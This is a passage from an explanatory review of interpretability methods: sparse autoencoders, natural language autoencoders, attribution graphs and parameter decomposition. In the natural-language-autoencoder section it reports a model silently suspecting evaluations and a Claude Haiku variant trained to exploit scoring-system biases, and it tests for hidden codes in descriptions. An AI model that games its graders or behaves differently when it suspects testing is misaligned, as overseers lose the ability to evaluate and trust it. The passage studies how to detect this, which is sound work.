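Nelson and colleagues tried to make them converge, also on Pythia-160M. They allowed negative coefficients, so that one entry could cover both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty based on their condition for identifiability, and finally an encoder that refines its answer in five steps. They measured the average similarity of matched entries, and how much the active entries overlap, meaning the share of entries active in either autoencoder that are active in both:

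| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of entries | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data with randomly placed features, the full version raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.997. On the language model, it had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs get stuck in different solutions, but real activations may also lack the structure that was built into the artificial data.

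Chen and colleagues report that a variant of their method learned more consistent entries than the usual methods did on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. More agreement between runs would make a dictionary more reproducible but would not by itself make it faithful. In the legal example, the combined entry has the lower L1 loss under every seed, so all the runs could agree on the same wrong dictionary.

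### Describing activations in words

Even a reproducible entry still needs a name. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of coefficients with ordinary text. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

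$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this objective. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly and measure reconstruction accuracy instead.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received such an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise many text fragments. They train the verbalizer to write a fragment's summary from the activation at the fragment's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

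Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer, rewarding it more the closer the reconstructor gets to the activation, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer's wording from drifting too far. The finished pairs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The objective alone therefore does not ensure readable descriptions, and the summaries partly determine what the descriptions look like.

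A readable description could also hide a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. Scores also improved during training on five tests where they knew something the activation should contain, but sometimes only a little. For example, accuracy on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

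Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model would rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the poem as intended, usually with "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the description captured something that affected the output, though the edited versions were not always coherent.

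But many specific statements in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same, probably because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong chronicle still points towards Korean history, and the activation for that topic may be close to the right one. When the researchers deleted individual statements, reconstruction worsened most for true statements, less for false statements on the right topic, and least for unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which statements were false.

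Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and so were statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These rules come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check. They might not apply to statements that attribute plans or suspicions to the model, which are harder to verify.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions change as expected in one such case, the suspicion that a conversation is a test. They examined 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its output. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected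 when they altered the activations directly. But on a test about blackmail, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own output did, so the rate is useful for comparing conditions but not for measuring how strongly the model suspects a test.

They also compared the method with sparse autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes. It had learned about these biases from invented research documents. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions could find this underlying cause without seeing the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. It had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system.

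However, the verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model and so inherited its knowledge of the invented documents. Even if the activation contained only the chocolate recipe, the verbalizer could have recognised it and supplied the explanation from its own weights. The description would still help an investigator find out what the model has learned, but it would be misleading as an account of that activation.

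## Attribution graphs: tracing how a language model reaches one output

A dictionary entry or verbal description of a single activation doesn't explain how earlier layers produced that activation or what later layers do with it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for joining features into an account of how a model arrives at one output. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

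### A model with readable parts

Sparse autoencoders don't suit this purpose well because they rebuild an activation from itself. A transcoder is a sparse model trained to imitate what a network layer does to its input. It receives the same input as an MLP, activates a few features, and predicts the MLP's output from them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output, then

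$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

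Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Errors in one layer affect the next. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence, so easy cases do not inflate the figure. The transcoder for Haiku has a higher reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the research model.

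That is too inaccurate for studying a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add a constant error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators at the values recorded from the original model.

The local model then gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. If a transcoder predicted only zeros, the error terms would supply the entire MLP output and the outputs would still match.

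### From one prompt to a graph

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Since attention and normalisation are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight that sums all the routes between them, and a feature's total input $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

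$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" has a threshold of 2. The feature for "ends in 6" is active at 2 and has a weight of 0.5, so its edge is 1.0. The feature for "ends in 9" is active at 1 and has a weight of 1.5, so its edge is 1.5. If an error term adds 0.3, the total is 2.8 and the sum feature is active. Removing either digit feature would reduce the total to 1.8 or less, and the sum feature would be inactive. The error term, which nobody can interpret, makes up about 11% of the total.

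Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

where $N^2$ covers paths of two steps, $N^3$ paths of three, and so on. A feature that supplies 40% of the input to another, which in turn supplies half of the input to an output, has an influence of 0.2 along that path. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten and all but about one edge in 500.

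The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so they grouped the three together. Automatic clustering did not work well enough for all the examples they wanted to explain. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this manual work.

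### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main pathways. One computes the last digit of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5". The other pathway estimates the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

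The features for particular combinations of digits act as a lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like them. A feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Suppose one received separate inputs $p(x)$ and $q(y)$ from the two numbers and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

at least one total on the right must also exceed the threshold. The feature would therefore be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

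Addition is a useful test because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This exposed mistakes in their labels. They had looked at examples of ordinary text and taken the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They would probably make more such mistakes with vaguer concepts, where they can't test every input.

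The graph also differs from the model's own explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same features as before, not the method taught in school.

Other descriptions of the computation besides the graph are also plausible. Ameisen and colleagues discuss Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers partly as waves, which is consistent with the clock algorithm from modular addition. The two accounts overlap, but some important features in the graph, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit a wave description. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

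### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features and add the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs. In the addition example, they set each group to the negative of its usual value. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91.

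In a more specific test, Haiku correctly dated a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995. Given the journal's founding year, the date is the sum of 36 and 1959, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same lookup feature outside arithmetic problems, and that the feature's label is roughly accurate.

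Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effect of one feature on another within that range is guaranteed to match the graph. Only indirect effects in later layers and changes in the model's answer are informative. Ameisen and colleagues also tended to change whole groups of features at once and to choose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

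They report several broader measures, mostly from the research model:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs to important nodes that do not come from error terms, in a representative graph | 80% |
| Share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens, in the same graph | 61% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of ablating it, over 20 prompts | 0.72 |
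| Agreement in direction between the effects of a change in the local and original models, one layer later | about 0.8 (1 is perfect) |

In the representative graph, 39% of the influence on the output therefore starts at error terms. An explanation can't be traced back past an error term, so modest gaps at each step add up to a large one over several steps. The agreement in the bottom row also gets much worse over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this measure, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the transcoder has learned the right mechanism.

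Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is a rough personal judgement. Their published examples come from the successes, and they say that even in those, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What the graphs leave out

Because attention is frozen, the graph leaves out part of the algorithm. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph runs straight from the earlier "Sally" to the output, omitting the step in which an induction head presumably matched the two occurrences of "Aunt". The programs of Huang and colleagues include that step, so their method explains more on this point, though for much smaller networks.

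Later work has tried to fill the gap. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention layers but did not find units that span several attention heads. Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts interpretability tools, lists another tool that traces how attention patterns form.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why those features are inactive, but a graph of active features omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Error terms can also obscure nearly everything on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled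 spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

### Shorter paths and faithful paths

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read partly by merging steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with one transcoder per layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced this chain with features in the first layer. But it also lost an interaction that the per-layer graph showed, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the original model has this interaction too.

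The training penalty makes this more likely. For layer $\ell$ it is

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ contains all the output weights of feature $i$. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$ however many layers it contributes to, and a chain of seven costs about $7\lambda$. Training therefore favours the shortcut even if the original model computes the result in seven steps. Lange and colleagues make the general case in a 2026 critique, which *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites, that cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits. Per-layer transcoders are not clearly better, however. In Anthropic's tests, their agreement with the original model after an intervention was broadly similar, and only 37% of the influence in the representative graph traced back to the prompt, compared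 with 61% for the cross-layer version.

Other groups have reproduced parts of the work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, jointly published replications and extensions. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure semi-autonomously, but notes possible differences in how sparse models break a mechanism into parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's own neurons and got similar results. If this holds in more cases, researchers could avoid some of the risk of using a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features, but their comparison used a simple cut-off that ignored weakly active neurons.

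### A negative result on GPT-2 small

An attempt to explain GPT-2 small with ordinary sparse autoencoders was much less successful. The project replicated a 2024 method by Marks and colleagues that finds circuits without a task chosen in advance. The method multiplies each feature's activation by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, giving a score that estimates how much the feature contributed to the prediction. It keeps the highest-scoring features at each stage of the network and uses slopes again to estimate the edges between them. Where one feature affects another both directly and through a third, it subtracts the indirect part to avoid counting it twice.

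The method passed a basic check on "Copyright (C", where it found a feature for words beginning with C that an earlier analysis had also identified. The replicators then examined the top feature just before the output for each of five prompts, reasoning that if this last step explained nothing, the rest of the graph could not help. The top feature matched the model's most likely next token on only two of the five. For "Make America Great", GPT-2 gave "Again" a probability of 95%, but the top feature promoted capitalised transition words.

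The two successes were a feature for closing brackets and one for the word "question". The edges were unhelpful even for these two, because the strongest inputs to both included a feature for casual exclamations and the others had no clear meaning. The replicators concluded that approximations made separately at each point in the network cannot be combined into a full explanation, and that cross-layer approximations are probably necessary.

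The failure is clear, but five prompts on one small model are weak evidence for its cause. Anthropic's method also uses transcoders instead of autoencoders, includes error terms, and was applied to larger models, and any of these could explain the difference. Comparing per-layer with cross-layer transcoders better isolates the effect of the cross-layer design. That comparison favours cross-layer transcoders, but partly because they shorten paths, which may be what makes them unfaithful.

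### Does explaining a graph explain the computation?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network should be an algorithm that one could run in its place. They object that attribution graphs, including those in their own paper on parameter components, do not describe the computation itself. Such a graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them.

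For example, one unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and another $x_1 x_2$. If both inputs are 1, both units output 1, and each output has a slope of 1 with respect to each input. A graph that multiplies activations by slopes therefore shows two edges of strength 1 for either unit. If both inputs are 2, the outputs are 3 and 4, a difference that can't be predicted from the graph for the first pair of inputs.

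The best reply is that Anthropic's graphs contain more than slopes. Every feature adds up its incoming edges and applies a known threshold, so the multiplying unit could not be a feature. Someone with the complete graph and the thresholds could recompute every feature active on that prompt. The interventions also show that some of these steps predict what the original model does when its features change. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves consider attribution graphs a useful basic picture of how information flows.

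This answers the objection only for the complete graph on a single prompt. Freezing attention hides any multiplication that attention heads perform, such as the multiplication Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. Changing 36 to 37 would require running the original model again to get new attention patterns and error terms. A pruned graph cannot exactly reproduce even the original output.

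A more general account would have to use the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with this for arithmetic. They found that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and similar combinations, which describes a rule and not just one sum. But across all features, many large weights connect features that are seldom or never active together, so these weights may have no effect in practice. Filtering out the weights between features that rarely occur together also removes connections that matter, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

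## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights into mechanisms

A transcoder only imitates part of a network, so it can produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. Parameter decomposition instead works on the original weights. It writes them as a sum of parameter components, looking for components such that the network needs only a few to process any single input.

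Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form one vector with an entry for every weight in the network. Subtracting this vector from the weights should change the output when the network uses the fact, and make no difference otherwise. The aim is to split the network's full list of weights $\theta$ into vectors of this kind:

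$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

The equation alone doesn't determine the components, since a weight of 5 can be split into 2 + 3 or 9 − 4. Braun and colleagues therefore also want each input to need as few components as possible, and each component to be simple, involving few layers and few directions within each layer. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the components sum to the weights. This is narrower than faithfulness to the network's internal computation, because components can sum exactly to the weights even if they have nothing to do with the steps the network takes.

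### From attribution to random ablation

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, proposed in January 2025, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. It also penalizes the full set of components for not adding up to the original weights, and each component for using more layers or directions than it needs.

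Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identify three problems with this method. Every component is as large as the whole network, so memory runs out quickly. The researcher has to choose $k$, although nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. Slopes are also often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

Their replacement, published in June 2025, saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

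$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

A subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. If $V_c = (1, 0)$ and $U_c = (2, 3)$, the activation (4, 7) extends 4 units along the reading direction, so the subcomponent outputs 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12). A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but one of its subcomponents takes 1,536 numbers to store. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Mechanisms that need several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers, have to be assembled afterwards.

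The new method also does not use $k$ or the slopes. A small helper network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, a number from 0 (removable without affecting the output) to 1 (not removable at all). Training multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its causal importance and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. Another penalty pushes the importance values towards zero, so they stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

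Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, and the model uses only the columns for the features present in an input, so the right decomposition has one component per column. Of the 20 subcomponents available, five came to match the columns and the rest shrank to almost nothing. The matches had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the columns, meaning they pointed the same way, and were 0.993 times as long. In a larger model with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 1.000 and the length ratio was 1.010. The earlier attribution-based method recovered components only about 0.9 times the correct length.

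Even the "known" mechanisms are debatable in a different toy model, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. For the matrix that carries the neurons' results onward, the attribution-based method had found about 100 components, one for each function, while the stochastic method found a single mechanism of rank 50. The researchers had been unsure which was correct, and now think the earlier answer came from a bad choice of $k$. Their arguments are reasonable, but this result is not a strong test of the stochastic method because it also helped them decide which answer was correct.

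Local loss landscape decomposition, a parallel line of work by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, also looks for directions in weight space such that each input uses only a few of them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes it as reconstructing gradients rather than weights. These gradients describe how a small change in each weight would affect the output on a particular example.

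Christensen and Smith extended the stochastic method from toy models to transformers. The original helper networks processed each position separately, but a word's importance can depend on its context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but a helper that receives only the word must give both the same importance. Christensen and Smith added attention to the helpers, then decomposed a two-layer transformer trained on an induction task. The method found the expected two steps, with a single subcomponent in each of the matrices that determine where the heads attend. Substituting the decomposed weights barely changed the model's output, with a divergence of about 0.0001. The attention pattern in the first layer changed much more, with a divergence of 0.385, though most of that attention may be irrelevant to the task.

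Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing the directions of two subcomponents, active on "obe" and "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on the golf sentence. But with so little text, most of the network's weights are unused, and training can build new computations out of them. They reduced this risk by replacing only some of the matrices at a time.

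### Why every combination must be removable

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete language model. They had found that a decomposition trained only with random ablations could do well on average, yet a deliberate search could find ablations of supposedly unneeded parts that left the model's predictions worse than random.

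A component can affect the output yet look unneeded if another component cancels its effect. Suppose component A raises the score of the word "dog" by 3 on some input and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the seemingly unneeded components together would count A and B as irrelevant. But removing only A lowers the score by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3, so a complete account of the network has to include both. VPD counts a set of components as unimportant only if no combination of full and partial removals within that set substantially changes the output.

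The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose A and B cancel on one sentence, but another sentence needs A alone. An explanation covering both sentences has to include A. If the explanation of the first sentence left out both parts, the combined explanation would fail on that sentence, because A would be present without B to cancel it.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of a decomposition that would pass the weaker test. It has a separate component for every text in the training data, built to produce the right output for that text, plus one last component that makes them all sum to the original weights. Switching on one component at a time would reproduce every output, but the result would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. It would fail VPD's requirement because switching on the components for other texts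 would spoil the output.

### How VPD works

For each weight matrix $W^l$, VPD learns rank-one subcomponents and keeps track of what they leave out:

$$W^l = \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^{T} + \Delta^l$$

The remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exact. It can be much more complicated than a subcomponent, so VPD fixes its causal importance at zero, meaning that the network should always work without it.

The causal importance function is now a single transformer. It takes the original model's activations at every decomposed matrix and predicts an importance $g$ for every subcomponent at every position in the text. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Finding out which subcomponents matter on a new text therefore depends on a larger network that nobody has interpreted, though ablation can check its predictions.

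Each subcomponent is then multiplied by an ablation mask $m$:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

If $g = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever $r$ is, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g = 0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. With $g = 0.4$ and $r = 0.5$, it is 0.7. Ideally, the masked model would give the same output as the original for every choice of the $r$ values. Testing them all is impossible, so VPD uses random values and values from an adversary, a search procedure that repeatedly adjusts $r$ in the direction that most damages the output.

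Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Property it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's masks | Faithfulness to the mechanism |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Faithfulness to the mechanism |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance | Minimality |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions | Simplicity |
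| Remainder size | Large entries in $\Delta^l$ | Subcomponents that sum to the weights |

The two minimality losses differ in how they treat a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. If $g_{t,c}$ is the importance of subcomponent $c$ at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of positions in a batch, the losses for one matrix are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{t'} g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big)$$

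The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the left-hand loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. Suppose one subcomponent is fully important at eight positions, four for each of its two jobs. Leaving aside the factor $1/N$, it contributes 8 to the count, and so would two separate subcomponents with four positions each. The frequency loss is 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 for the two separate ones, so it favours splitting the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency loss partly because they had seen signs of subcomponents with two unrelated jobs in some decompositions.

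### Decomposing a language model

They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 were in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At an average position in a text, about 205 were active, or 2.1% of those in use.

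Storing the 38,912 rank-one subcomponents takes about 121 million numbers. It would take about 1.1 trillion if each were a full component of the kind used in the attribution-based method.

The table compares the original model's loss on new text with the loss of several decomposed versions, all without the remainder:

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
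| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column converts the loss to a point in the original model's training. A value of 11.8% means that the decomposed version predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training compute. The measure is demanding because late training improves the loss only slightly, and it shows how far a loss of 2.94 still is from the original model's. The version with every subcomponent switched on scores well because its weights are nearly the original ones. The versions with only the important subcomponents test the explanation better, and they score between 8% and 12%.

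Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure of this kind. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries recovered 10%. VPD reached a similar figure while replacing nearly all of a different model, but the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is rough.

The subcomponents also cover attention, which the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku held fixed. Most subcomponents in the query and key matrices span several heads. In the second layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating others in the same matrix had little effect. Analyzing each head separately would have split this mechanism into several pieces.

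### How robust the decomposition is

The random masks in the table could easily miss the most harmful combinations. The researchers therefore ran the adversary for longer and measured the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, where zero means that they are identical:

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
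| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model does much worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Yet the adversary could fully control only the remainder and the subcomponents with zero causal importance.

The decomposition is not fully faithful by VPD's own definition, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. The results support a weaker claim, that random removals do limited harm and that removals found by a short search for harmful ones do moderate harm. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is enough for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

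They suggest, however, requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, rather than to every possible removal. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input does not use still add a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 100 such circuits, half of which add 0.01 to a score and half of which subtract 0.01. The noise cancels, so leaving all 100 out of the explanation seems fair. But an unrestricted adversary could remove only the 50 that subtract, which would raise the score by 0.5. To be robust to this, the explanation would have to include every circuit in the network.

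This is a good reason not to expect a divergence of zero, but it probably doesn't explain a divergence of 25. The test used the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, to stop the adversary from exploiting noise peculiar to one text. But the adversary had so many masks to adjust that it may still have found noise to exploit. The researchers suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

### Comparison with transcoders

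When VPD and transcoders were each trained on their usual objective, replacing all four MLP layers raised the model's loss less with VPD than with transcoders that had the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. But VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, which the test also measured, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

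Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output, and VPD's clear advantage disappeared. In the setting the new transcoders were trained for, the best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

The transcoders did badly outside the setting they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations at every layer, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Testing each kind in the other's setting raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5, depending on the transcoder, while VPD's results hardly changed. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to correct for one another's errors rather than to copy what each layer does.

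VPD had an advantage here too, because its training replaces a different random selection of matrices at each step and so covers mixtures of both settings. Transcoders trained on such a mixture might also have been more stable, but the experiment did not include them. Even so, VPD's structure should help it, because its masked model is always the original network with some weights reduced, which leaves less room for a different computation.

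Extra capacity also affected the methods differently. Transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given, partly through feature splitting, while VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half, twice or four times the standard number. (This count includes only those active at least once per million tokens, so it is lower than 9,972.)

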